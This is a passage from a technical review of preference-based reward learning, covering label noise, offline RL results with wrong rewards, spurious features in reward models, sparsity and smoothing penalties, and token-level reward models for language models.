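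Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties. The robot's first movements are mostly random, and people labelled many pairs equal. The oracle never did, because two sums of finely graded rewards are almost never identical. This fits the B-Pref result that the Equal labeller can be more useful than the oracle. Two sets of labels can lead to similar returns even if they often disagree. The crowd and the oracle gave the same label to only 58% of first-round pairs for running, 71% for standing and 75% for walking.

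Agreement among people wasn't a good guide to which labels were useful. Training on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement gave scores of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for a random selection. Only running scored higher than with the random selection, at 1.08 compared with 1.01. The reward model might soon have got the clearest pairs right without those labels. Training on the pairs with the least agreement gave lower scores than the random selection on all three tasks.

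By the last round, people agreed much more than at the start, but their labels no longer helped the agent as much as the oracle's did. The researchers conclude that people find it hard to guide behaviour that is already close to the target. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the same reward produced the oracle's labels and measured the agents' success. The agent that people trained to walk was in fact running, with both feet off the ground at times, and people may have been satisfied with a gait that this reward scores lower.

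### What a good policy reveals about the reward

Beyond returns, these benchmarks offer little evidence about the recovered reward. Lee and colleagues plotted recovered and true rewards over time for agents trained with PEBBLE, and found them "reasonably well-aligned" apart from their scale. However, the labels came from the oracle, the true rewards were dense, and the plots covered only steps that a trained agent takes. As with the expert's driving in mountain car, the plots wouldn't show errors elsewhere. They also don't cover the flawed labellers, so they can't show whether wrong labels make the reward more jagged.

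Returns are a poor measure of jaggedness because they sum rewards over many steps. Suppose each step's reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 1,000 steps, the total error has a standard deviation of about 3, while a true improvement of 0.1 per step adds 100. An agent can therefore learn the right behaviour from a reward that looks very noisy in a plot. Errors tied to particular states are more dangerous because the agent can keep revisiting a state where the error is positive.

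In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try anything new. Such an agent may not need the reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in such recordings with 0 or with the average reward in the data. Some of their results are below.

| Recorded data | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
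|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Small maze, random destinations | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze, random destinations | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On the robot tasks, an uninformative reward did almost as well as the true one, and sometimes better. The learning algorithm copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. If all rewards are 0, every action has the same weight, so the agent imitates the data. This works well if the data show the desired behaviour. In the mazes, the recorded agent travels to random places, so the learner needs a reward to learn where to go.

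In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents to control Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. They replaced the reward for each recorded step with either a random number between 0 and 1 or the true reward with its sign reversed. These agents often did much better than the recorded behaviour, and in some cases better than agents trained on the true reward. Results were similar with several algorithms on dozens of data sets.

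Li and colleagues trace this to cautious algorithms and helpful data. Offline algorithms treat anything outside the data as bad, so the agent favours behaviour that keeps it within the recordings for a long time. Recordings often stop when the robot falls or fails, so the longest ones show success. An agent that avoids leaving the data therefore learns to stay upright, whatever its reward.

This caution doesn't protect agents that learn by trial and error, which Li and colleagues describe as much more sensitive to wrong rewards. But these agents can also benefit from similar clues. If an episode ends when the robot falls, a reward of 1 for every step is enough to teach it to stay up. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their robot tasks for this reason, and covered the score in the Atari games so that the reward model couldn't read it.

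Later researchers have responded by changing how they test algorithms. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises the standard offline data sets because algorithms trained on wrong rewards can do well on them. Li and colleagues recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to measure how well it can do from the data alone. Shin and colleagues kept only tasks in which uninformative rewards substantially reduced performance.

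Comparison with a constant reward matters when interpreting the paper's own results, which are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100. On the expert Half-cheetah data, a reward learned from oracle labels scored 176, but a constant reward scores 106, so the result is weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate. In the small maze, the learned reward scored 93.5 after at most 15 comparisons, while a constant reward scores only 13. Despite its lower score, the maze result is much better evidence that the comparisons taught the model something about the true reward.

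## Irrelevant features and sparse reward models

A robot's reward model may receive dozens of measurements at each step, such as joint angles, speeds and distances, even if the true reward depends on only a few of them. Such a reward is sparse in its features, but it isn't necessarily 0 at most steps. Half-cheetah's true reward, for example, depends almost entirely on forward speed but is non-zero at nearly every step, while a reward of 1 for reaching an exact pose depends on every joint but is 0 at almost every step. Jenner and Gleave's sparsity cost measures the size of the rewards after training. Limiting the features that a model uses is a different kind of regularisation, which acts during training.

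### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien and colleagues studied how reward models go wrong when their inputs include features that the true reward ignores. They recorded expert agents that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. An oracle compared every pair of recordings by true reward, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. The three main tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target, and two tasks in which a robot arm feeds a person or scratches an itch on their arm.

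With the largest data set, the models predicted at least 92% of new comparisons correctly, but agents trained on the recovered rewards did very badly.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | True return, recovered reward | True return, true reward | Success, recovered reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
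| Itch scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

These agents scored higher under the recovered rewards than the agents trained on the true reward did, so the reinforcement learning had worked and the fault was in the recovered rewards.

In Reacher, the arm learned to fold up and spin. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and the force applied, which make up five of the model's 13 inputs. In the recordings, joint speed happened to be correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose this weight adds 0.01 to the reward per unit of speed. The bonus is only 0.05 per step at a speed of 5, which rarely changes which recording is preferred, but it is 2 per step at a speed of 200, which can outweigh the penalty for missing the target. The new comparisons couldn't reveal the problem because they came from the same mix of expert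 and random behaviour as the training data.

More data didn't reliably help. In Reacher, increasing the comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 4% to 10% but lowered the true return from −13 to −43. Larger networks didn't reliably help either, and the models already penalised squared weights. Tien and colleagues also tried 50 rounds of new comparisons that included the latest agent's behaviour, but returns stayed low. Half-cheetah was an exception. The reward recovered from its largest data set correctly ranked the agent trained on the true reward higher, probably because the one feature that matters was among the inputs.

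To see how much perfect feature selection could achieve, the researchers removed every feature that doesn't affect the true reward. This greatly improved the Reacher agent but didn't help in Feeding. In most of the Feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower signed distance, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. As a result, the agent moved the spoon behind the person's head. The true reward depends on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, so selecting the right features can't correct this error.

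Removing too many features can also hurt performance. In a version of Feeding where the recovered reward worked well, hiding some features that the true reward depends on, including what happened to the food, cut the success rate from 97% to 4%. The agent still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

### Rewiring the network's inputs

Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, introduce R2N (Robust-to-Noise), which selects features automatically. In an ordinary network, every input feature connects to every unit in the first layer, and each connection has a weight. R2N changes these connections as follows:

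1. Before training, it deletes a random 80% of them.
2. After every 100 training updates, it deletes the weakest fifth of those that remain, meaning the ones with weights closest to 0.
3. It then adds the same number of new connections in the places where they would reduce the loss fastest.

A missing connection is equivalent to a weight of 0, so the program can compute the gradient, which is how quickly the loss would change if that weight moved away from 0. Different comparisons tend to push the weight of a useful feature in the same direction, so its gradient is large, while the pushes on a random feature's weight mostly cancel. R2N also rewires the inputs of the agent's own networks this way.

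To test R2N, Muslimani and colleagues added features to five simulated control tasks, each a random number redrawn at every step. Cheetah-run, for example, went from 17 features to 171. Such features can make a recovered reward jagged. If a model gives each of the 154 random features a weight of 0.05, together they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.62 to the reward at every step.

The table shows the average true return over 14 runs for PEBBLE with and without R2N, using labels from a simulated labeller. The highest possible return is 1,000.

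| Task | Random features | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with R2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 90% | 400 | 660 | 717 |
| Walker-walk | 90% | 4,000 | 341 | 455 |
| Cheetah-run | 90% | 1,000 | 238 | 405 |
| Quadruped-walk | 70% | 4,000 | 185 | 309 |
| Humanoid-stand | 70% | 10,000 | 6 | 128 |

R2N also improved two other algorithms on all five tasks. The relative gain for PEBBLE ranged from 9% to more than 1,900%, but the largest gain came from a humanoid that still scored only 128 out of 1,000. On Cheetah-run without random features, PEBBLE scored 765 and R2N 710, so R2N recovered about a third of what PEBBLE lost to the noise.

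Much of the gain seems to come from the agent's networks rather than the reward model. In a separate set of five runs on Cheetah-run, PEBBLE scored 238. Rewiring only the reward model raised the score to 265, a difference that could easily be chance. Rewiring only the agent's networks gave 327, and rewiring both gave 385. A sparse reward model therefore seems to help more once the agent can also ignore the noise.

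An L1 penalty on the reward model's weights scored 240, no better than plain PEBBLE. This penalty left the agent's networks unchanged, so it should be compared with rewiring the reward model alone, which scored 265. Randomly deleting 80% of the connections in both the reward model and the agent, without replacing them, scored 377. So on this task, nearly all of the improvement in final return came from having fewer connections, although rewiring did speed up learning. Rewiring mattered more on Humanoid-stand, where it scored 155 and fixed connections scored 81.

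In a harder test, each random feature had the same distribution of values as a real one. With 4,000 labels on Cheetah-run, R2N's return fell from 434 to 220 and PEBBLE's from 263 to 94. On Walker-walk, R2N no longer had a clear advantage. In both tests, the random features varied independently of the true reward, so they couldn't mislead a model as joint speed did in Reacher, and the experiments don't show whether R2N can ignore a feature that correlates with the reward.

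### How many comparisons sparsity saves

In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) calculate how much a learner can gain from sparsity. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, of which at most *k* have non-zero weights. The learner sees *n* comparisons with sampled labels. Its error is the squared difference between the recovered and true reward gaps, averaged over the compared pairs.

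Without the sparsity assumption, the best achievable error in the worst case is proportional to *d*/*n*. With it, the error is proportional to

$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}$$

Suppose *k* = 10 out of *d* = 1,000 features matter. Then *k* log(*d*/*k*) is about 46. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 460 comparisons, compared with 10,000 without sparsity. If 100 features matter, it takes about 2,300.

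The logarithm comes from having to find the right features. The number of possible sets of *k* features out of *d* is enormous, but its logarithm is only about *k* log(*d*/*k*), and each comparison can rule out many sets at once.

The method that achieves this rate has to try every set, and there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. A practical alternative is to add a penalty on the absolute weights to the loss:

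$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|\theta_j|$$

Here θⱼ is the weight on feature *j*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every weight towards 0 with the same force, however small the weight, so weights that barely improve the fit become exactly 0. A squared penalty usually leaves many small weights instead, much as it spread out the spike in the five-square row. Ng proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (2004) that the number of examples needed with the absolute penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features.

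Yao and colleagues prove that the error with this penalty is at most proportional to *k* log(*d*)/*n* if the features don't overlap too much. Without that condition, their guarantee weakens to the square root of this quantity. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, the two guarantees are about 0.007 and 0.083, again ignoring constants. The rate without sparsity is 0.1, so most of the guaranteed improvement disappears when features overlap heavily.

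In tests on synthetic comparisons with 100 features, fitting with the penalty gave lower errors than fitting without it, especially when few features mattered or there were few comparisons.

They also tested the penalty on reward models built from language models, using real preference data instead of simulated labels. The features were the outputs of the language model's second-to-last layer, which are 2,048 numbers for Llama-3.2-1B. When they trained only the final weights, the penalty raised accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3%. On one data set, the model used about 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. Because this share grew with the data, the experiment doesn't show that human preferences depend on a small, fixed set of features.

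When the whole language model was trained, the penalty raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B rose from 66.8% to 67.7%. Even this gain may be overstated, because the reported penalty strength was the one with the best average accuracy out of 13 tried. The theory assumes fixed features. If the whole network can change, it can double a feature and halve its weight, which lowers the penalty without changing the reward.

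### Many small terms

An absolute-value penalty can remove real parts of the reward. Suppose it subtracts 0.15 from the size of every weight and sets weights smaller than 0.15 to 0. If the true reward depends on a single feature with a weight of 1, that feature keeps a weight of 0.85. If the true reward is the sum of 100 independent features with weights of 0.1, the penalty removes all of them. The two true rewards have the same variance if all the features have equal variance, but the second recovered reward would be constant. It would have no noise, but it would also contain no information about the true reward.

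Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, show this effect in simulations with 1,000 features, of which 30 or 50 matter equally, and between about 4,900 and 60,000 comparisons. The penalty almost never selected an irrelevant feature, but it nearly always missed at least one relevant feature when the true weights were small. As the weights grew, the chance of finding all the relevant features rose sharply from 0 to 1. More comparisons made smaller weights detectable, while having more relevant features made detection harder.

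Sparsity can still help when nobody knows how many features matter. Liu and colleagues also predicted the results of Hong Kong horse races from 2,879 features. Their penalised model picked the winner in 19.2% of test races, compared with 16.2% for a model that used every feature and 16.6% for one that used only each horse's overall ability.

Whether a reward is sparse also depends on the features used to describe the task. In itch scratching, a successful scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, move far enough and not press too hard. Tien and colleagues gave their reward model all the measurements needed to detect a scratch, but it failed to learn the rule. Performance improved greatly when they added a single feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

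### When the wrong feature fits equally well

A sparse model can also put weight on the wrong feature. Suppose the true reward depends on an object's size, but in every comparison the larger object is also red. If size and colour differ by the same amount in each pair, the absolute-value penalty is the same for a weight of 1 on size, 1 on colour, or 0.5 on each. If the colour feature has twice the numerical range, a weight of 0.5 on colour fits as well as a weight of 1 on size and has a smaller penalty. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee that excludes such cases by requiring that the relevant features don't predict the irrelevant ones too well.

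In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with a robot arm that has to pick up the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons, the larger cube was always red. The reward model predicted 98% of new comparisons correctly when the larger cube was still red, but only 54% when the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, the swap reduced accuracy from 83% to 17%, so the model was mostly following colour. Reward models for language models can similarly rely on misleading features, such as response length and style (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, 2026).

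More comparisons of the same kind can't separate size from colour. Hwang and colleagues trained a model on two tasks, picking up the larger cube, which was red, and placing the larger cube, which was blue. Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the ordinary method. They then added the reason "the cube is larger" to each label and trained the model to predict each preference from the part of its internal features that matched the reason. With 1,000 comparisons per task, this raised accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours from 60% to 82%. With 2,000, accuracy reached 91%. When only a quarter of the labels had reasons, it still reached 78%.

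## Training with a penalty on jumps in reward

Removing irrelevant inputs eliminates one cause of a jagged reward, but a model with the right inputs can still give very different rewards to neighbouring steps. Some researchers discourage this by adding a penalty on jumps to the training loss. Jenner and Gleave's smoothness cost also measures jumps, but they search for a smoother reward after training, using shaping that preserves the optimal policy. A penalty during training changes which reward the model learns, so it can both remove errors that shaping can't and introduce new ones.

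### An idea from learning by demonstration

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, taught robots from demonstrations instead of comparisons. A neural network learned a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Many different costs can explain the same few demonstrations, so the researchers added a penalty to help choose among them. With $c_t$ for the cost at step *t*, it is

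$$\sum_t \left[(c_{t+1}-c_t)-(c_t-c_{t-1})\right]^2$$

The expression in square brackets is the change in slope from one step to the next, so the penalty is zero when the cost falls at a steady rate, however steep the fall.

Earlier methods penalised the size of the network's weights. Finn and colleagues thought this was often insufficient, because two weights of the same size can affect the cost very differently. They applied their penalty to the network's output instead. It was meant to remove rapid fluctuations, which often indicate overfitting, and so make it easier to train a new policy on the finished cost.

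Their robot experiments give mixed evidence on that last point. When the robot learned the policy and the cost together, it poured almonds into a cup successfully in 84.7% of attempts, but policies trained afterwards on the finished cost succeeded in only 34%. In a second task, placing a dish in a rack, both approaches succeeded every time. The researchers explain that for complex motions, the learned cost tends to be accurate only near the demonstrations. A penalty on jumps along recorded motions does little to correct the cost elsewhere.

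### LEOPARD

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, adapted this idea for a method called LEOPARD, which learns from comparisons, demonstrations or both. They penalise the jumps themselves instead of changes in slope. For an episode of *n* steps with recovered rewards $\hat r_1$ to $\hat r_n$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\left(\hat r_{t+1}-\hat r_t\right)^2$$

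and the program averages this over all the episodes it has stored. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a related penalty for language models, which acts between successive tokens of a text.

The labels in LEOPARD compare segments of 16 or 32 steps, but the penalty covers whole episodes of 250 or 1,000 steps, so it also affects steps that no comparison includes. Suppose the labels fix the reward at 0 on one step and at 1 on the goal ten steps later, and leave the steps between them free. A single jump adds 1 to the sum of squares, while an even climb of 0.1 per step adds 0.1. The penalty favours a reward that rises gradually towards the goal, which Brown and colleagues expected to be easier for an agent to learn from.

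The experiments tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 random seeds per setting. A simulated labeller sampled the preferences with β = 1, and the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward.

The table shows the average final true return. The last column gives the better of two rival methods, each at its best setting.

| Task | LEOPARD, comparisons only | LEOPARD, comparisons and demonstrations | Best rival, comparisons and demonstrations |
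|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4,960 | 5,650 | 1,540 |
| Cliff walking | −252 | 670 | 1 |
| Lunar lander | −163 | −140 | −684 |
| Ant | 1,510 | 2,630 | 150 |

LEOPARD easily outperformed the other methods on every task, but the gains can't be credited to smoothing because LEOPARD also uses demonstrations differently and learns from how they rank against each other. Brown and colleagues report that the penalty worked well, but neither the paper nor its appendices include a run without it. They also measured only returns, so the results don't show whether the penalty made the recovered rewards less jagged.

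Cliff walking is the most relevant of the four tasks because its true reward changes suddenly. The agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, or 5 if the agent is at the goal, and a fall has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. When labeling the comparisons, however, the researchers replaced the jump at the goal with a reward that rises gradually from −1 near the start to 5 near the goal, to imitate people's sense of progress. The experiment therefore can't show whether the penalty would have blurred a sudden goal reward.

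Even with these easier labels, agents that learned only from comparisons averaged −252. An agent that spends all 250 steps away from the goal without falling scores −250, so these agents probably almost never reached the goal. The penalty may have contributed to this failure, or the agents may have explored too little.

### SPLASH

Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, penalise both jumps and changes in slope, using absolute values instead of squares. Leaving out the division by the number of steps, their penalty is

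$$10\sum_t\left|\hat r_{t+1}-\hat r_t\right| \;+\; 20\sum_t\left|\hat r_{t+2}-2\hat r_{t+1}+\hat r_t\right|$$

The table below is an illustration, not a published experiment. It applies the three penalties to three simple rewards over 100 steps, again without dividing by the number of steps.

| Reward over time | Squared jumps (LEOPARD) | Squared changes in slope (Finn and colleagues) | Weighted absolute values (SPLASH) |
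|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| Climbs from 0 to 1 over ten steps and stays there | 0.1 | 0.02 | 14 |
| Alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 | 1 | 3.9 | 491 |

All three penalties are larger for the jump than for the gradual climb. The jump's penalty is 100 times the climb's under the 2016 penalty, ten times under LEOPARD's and less than four times under SPLASH's. SPLASH's penalty on the alternating reward, which is faint, constant noise, is about ten times its penalty on the jump, whereas LEOPARD's is the same for both. SPLASH's penalty should therefore be better at removing noise while keeping a few real jumps, much as the absolute penalty was in the five-square row.

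Crowley and colleagues tested SPLASH on a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of two boats. Keeping a sharp jump in reward is useful here because a capture changes the state of the game at once. They recorded 50 games in which a person chose high-level moves such as "attack" or "guard", and trained a policy to copy these choices. This policy beat the game's standard opponent in 99 of 100 games.

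They then made the copied policy worse by having it choose its moves at random 50%, 67%, 83% or 100% of the time in four sets of 100 games. The program labelled a game with less random play as better than one with more, and discarded the pair if the supposedly better game had a worse score or outcome. No reward function generated these preferences, so there is no true per-step reward to compare with the recovered one. The nearest substitute is the game score, which is the team's captures minus its opponent's.

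SPLASH's predicted totals followed the final scores much more closely than those of D-REX, an earlier method that also ranks behaviour by the amount of random play. The researchers also plotted the recovered reward over one game and marked each capture. SPLASH's curve rose when the team scored and fell when the opponent did. D-REX's curve was so noisy that these events didn't stand out.

The same plot shows the effect of removing parts of SPLASH one at a time, including the smoothing penalty. Crowley and colleagues conclude that the parts help to reduce noise and track progress. This is the most direct evidence in either study that penalising jumps makes a recovered reward less jagged, but it comes from a single game and includes no numbers. We would also expect the penalty to smooth the curve whether or not it made the reward more accurate. A better test is whether captures stand out more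 clearly with the penalty than without it.

The researchers also did not train an agent on the recovered reward. They ran three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, with one win, one loss and one draw, but the boats followed the copied policy, which predates the reward model. The games show that this policy works outside the simulator but provide no evidence about the reward, although the researchers describe the results as evidence that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for realistic tasks.

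### Softening the labels instead

The word "smoothing" also refers to the label smoothing that Lee and colleagues tried in B-Pref. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, use these softened labels to stop the model from becoming overconfident about the few pairs it has seen. For labels of 1 − ε and ε, where ε is a small number, the best gap between the two segments' total rewards is

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

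Nothing in this method compares neighbouring steps.

Even so, softening the labels seems to make the reward less jagged. Bai and colleagues trained agents with oracle labels on Cheetah Run, where a simulated robot has to run fast, and Window Open, where a robot arm has to open a window. They plotted the recovered and true rewards over time on the same scale. With softened labels, the recovered reward varied less and stayed closer to the true one. Like the plots of expert driving in mountain car, these curves cover only the steps that a trained agent takes, and the paper gives no measure of the difference.

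One possible explanation is that every network in STAR can output only rewards between −1 and 1. If the loss keeps pushing the totals apart, more steps get rewards near one of these limits, and a small change in the robot's position can flip the reward from one limit to the other. With ε = 0.05, a gap of 2.9 between two 50-step segments requires an average difference of only 0.06 per step, so the rewards can stay well inside the limits.

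Softened labels also improved the agents' behaviour. STAR has a second component, which keeps the agent close to actions whose value its past experience supports. The researchers removed each component separately, then both. Cheetah Run is scored by true return and the other two tasks by success rate. Sweep Into is the sweeping task from B-Pref.

| Task | Number of labels | Full method | Without softened labels | Without the second component | Without either |
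|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 100 | 714 | 609 | 580 | 492 |
| Window Open | 100 | 65% | 50% | 41% | 10% |
| Sweep Into | 4,000 | 81% | 60% | 51% | 42% |

Softened labels helped on every task, with or without the second component. The gains in B-Pref were marginal, perhaps because B-Pref used softened labels to limit the damage from wrong labels, whereas STAR's labels were correct but few. In STAR, tasks with more labels did best with a smaller ε, which suggests that the model overfits less when it has more data.

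*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) also uses softened labels, but notes that because the labels compare whole trajectories, the method can't accurately tell good actions from bad ones within a trajectory. Softening the labels changes the best-fitting gap between two trajectories' total rewards, but not how each total is divided among its steps. It would therefore leave the zigzag in the five-square row unchanged, while a penalty on jumps would at least limit its size.

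### When the true reward is smooth

A theoretical result might seem to support smoothing, but it concerns another kind of smoothness. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a limit on the error of a neural network fitted to *N* comparisons. The limit depends on how smoothly the true reward varies with the state, which they measure by a number β (unrelated to the β that sets label noise). If β is 1, a small change in the state changes the reward by at most a proportional amount. If β is 2, the slope also changes gradually. For a reward with *d* inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the squared error is at most proportional to

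$$N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$$

Smoother rewards take far fewer comparisons to learn. With ten inputs, halving this guaranteed error takes about 4,100 times as many comparisons if β is 1, 128 times if β is 2, and eight times if β is 10. These figures come from an upper limit on the error, so a network may do much better in practice.

Luo and colleagues also give an upper bound on the true reward that an agent loses by choosing the action with the highest recovered reward. In general, this bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error. If the best action is always clearly better than the others, the bound is close to proportional to the squared error itself. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 then gives a bound of about 0.001 instead of 0.1. An inaccurate recovered reward can therefore still identify the best action, as long as the errors are smaller than the gaps between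 actions.

Smoothness across states guarantees smoothness over time only if the state changes little at each step. Suppose the reward rises by 1 for every metre a car travels along a road. This is a very smooth function of position, but if the car covers 20 metres per step, the reward changes by 20 at every step. Conversely, a reward that jumps at a doorway looks smooth over time if the agent never goes through the door.

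There are other reasons the result doesn't justify a penalty on jumps. It applies to comparisons between two actions in the same state, and Luo and colleagues leave comparisons of trajectories to future work. The smoothness it requires is a property of the true reward, and the network has no penalty to encourage smoothness. The guarantee also excludes many sparse rewards. For example, a reward of 1 inside a target area and 0 elsewhere has a jump at the boundary, so it doesn't meet the smoothness condition for any β.

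### Does smoothing blur a sudden goal reward?

The main objection to penalising jumps is that some true rewards jump. A penalty shrinks the jumps caused by reaching the goal as well as those caused by noise. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that sharp changes are sometimes preferable, but report that slowly changing costs were adequate for every behaviour they tested. Their tasks, such as inserting a peg and pouring almonds, involve steady progress towards a target, which suits such costs.

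The usual reply is that an agent learns more easily from a gradual reward. Some evidence comes from a related technique, in which researchers spread a known reward over neighbouring steps before training a model to predict it. *DreamSmooth* (2023) found that this helped on sparse-reward tasks where the exact moment of a reward is hard to predict. Without smoothing, a model that predicts the reward a few steps early or late has a large error even though it is almost right. But in the survival game Crafter, better reward predictions didn't lead to better behaviour, possibly because the model also predicted more rewards that never came.

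*SLOPE* (2026) reports that smoothing over time fails when the only reward is for success. In its comparison, smoothing spread each reward along a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight steps, which reduces a single-step reward of 1 to a peak of about 0.05. An episode without a success has no reward to spread, so smoothing gives the agent no guidance until it first succeeds. On several robot-arm tasks, agents trained with smoothing learned more slowly and succeeded less often than agents trained with *SLOPE*'s own method.

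A penalty on jumps has the same limitation if every label involving the goal is missing. If the labels mark the goal as valuable, the penalty can make the learned reward rise gradually toward the goal, as in the ten-step example above. The stored episodes must still include steps near the goal.

A penalty on jumps could also make the model understate sudden losses. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found that smoothing rewards helped in most of its environments, but that smoothing negative rewards did harm because it encouraged the agent to move towards bad states. LEOPARD's cliff shows how a squared penalty could have a similar effect. A fall takes the true reward from −1 to −100 and back, which adds about 79 to the penalty for a 250-step episode. But a gap of 10 between two segments is enough to predict the right label 99.995%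 of the time. The model can therefore shrink the drop from 99 to about 10, which cuts the penalty to less than 1 with little effect on how well it predicts the labels. In this grid a fall is never worthwhile, so the agent should still avoid the edge. In a task with a risky shortcut, such a small loss could make the risk look worth taking.

The safety of a gradual goal reward also depends on whether reaching the goal ends the episode. Suppose it does, and smoothing splits a goal reward of 1 into 0.5 at the goal and 0.5 on the square before it. With γ at 0.9, staying on the earlier square forever earns a return of 5, while moving to the goal earns 0.5, so the agent never finishes. A gradual reward is much safer if the episode has a fixed length and the agent can stay at the goal. The agent then still does best at the goal, provided that the reward is highest there and the episode is long enough.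 Brown and colleagues gave all four of their tasks a fixed length, and in cliff walking they rewarded the agent for every step it spent at the goal. Potential shaping avoids the problem in both cases.

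## Language models: noisy scores within a response

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers usually make a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. The network outputs a score after every token, but the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the scores after the last tokens of two responses to the same prompt. The labels therefore constrain the earlier scores even less than the rewards in the five-square row, each of which was at least part of a segment's total.

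Noise in the earlier scores is harmless for some purposes. Suppose a developer uses the change in score at each token as that token's reward, and gives an empty response a score of 0. If the scores after three tokens are 2, −1 and 3, the rewards are 2, −3 and 4, which add up to the last score, 3. The total would still be 3 if the first two scores were different. The earlier scores act as a potential, so without discounting they can't change which response is best. The noise does matter if someone uses the earlier scores to judge an unfinished response or to find where a finished one went wrong.

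### Predicting the last score from every token

To make the earlier scores meaningful, Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, introduces Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM). It adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. With $r_k$ for the score after token *k* and $r_K$ for the last score, they are

$$L_{\text{look-ahead}}=\sum_{k<K}\left(r_k-r_K\right)^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(r_{k-1}-r_k\right)^2$$

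The look-ahead term has a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness term a weight of 0.1. Both terms use a stop-gradient, which treats the later score as a fixed target during training, so they adjust only the earlier score.

The look-ahead term makes each score an average of the possible final scores. Suppose half of the responses that begin in a certain way end with a score of 3 and the other half with −1. The earlier score that minimises the average squared difference from these final scores is 1, the expected final score given the text so far. The smoothness term leads to the same result one token at a time, by moving each score to the average of the scores that can follow it, which are themselves averages of later scores. Reinforcement learning algorithms train value functions on the same two kinds of target.

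The stop-gradient matters when a single token settles the outcome. Suppose the next token decides whether the final score is 3 or −1, and one more token ends the response. With the stop-gradient, the smoothness term is lowest when the score jumps from 1 to 3, or from 1 to −1, at the decisive token. Without it, the penalty also pulls the later score toward the earlier one, and the best compromise for a final score of 3 goes from 1 to 2 to 3. LEOPARD's penalty in control tasks can blur real jumps in this way, although it smooths the rewards themselves rather than a running prediction of the outcome.

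Nikulkov also uses the stop-gradient to protect the last score, and reports that accuracy on full responses falls faster without it. But in the paper's tables for the look-ahead term, the model without the stop-gradient was more accurate on full responses at six of the seven weights tested. At a weight of 0.1, for example, it scored 90.8%, compared with 88.3% with the stop-gradient.

### Smoother and more informative scores

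The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3, a family of open language models. Halfway accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response already has the higher score at its midpoint. TC-λ is an earlier method that Nikulkov adapted for comparison.

| Model | Training | Accuracy, full response | Accuracy, halfway | Mean squared change per token | Mean squared gap to last score |
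|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Ordinary | 90.3% | 52.0% | 4.27 | 10.68 |
| 8B | TC-λ | 90.0% | 62.0% | 0.34 | 3.88 |
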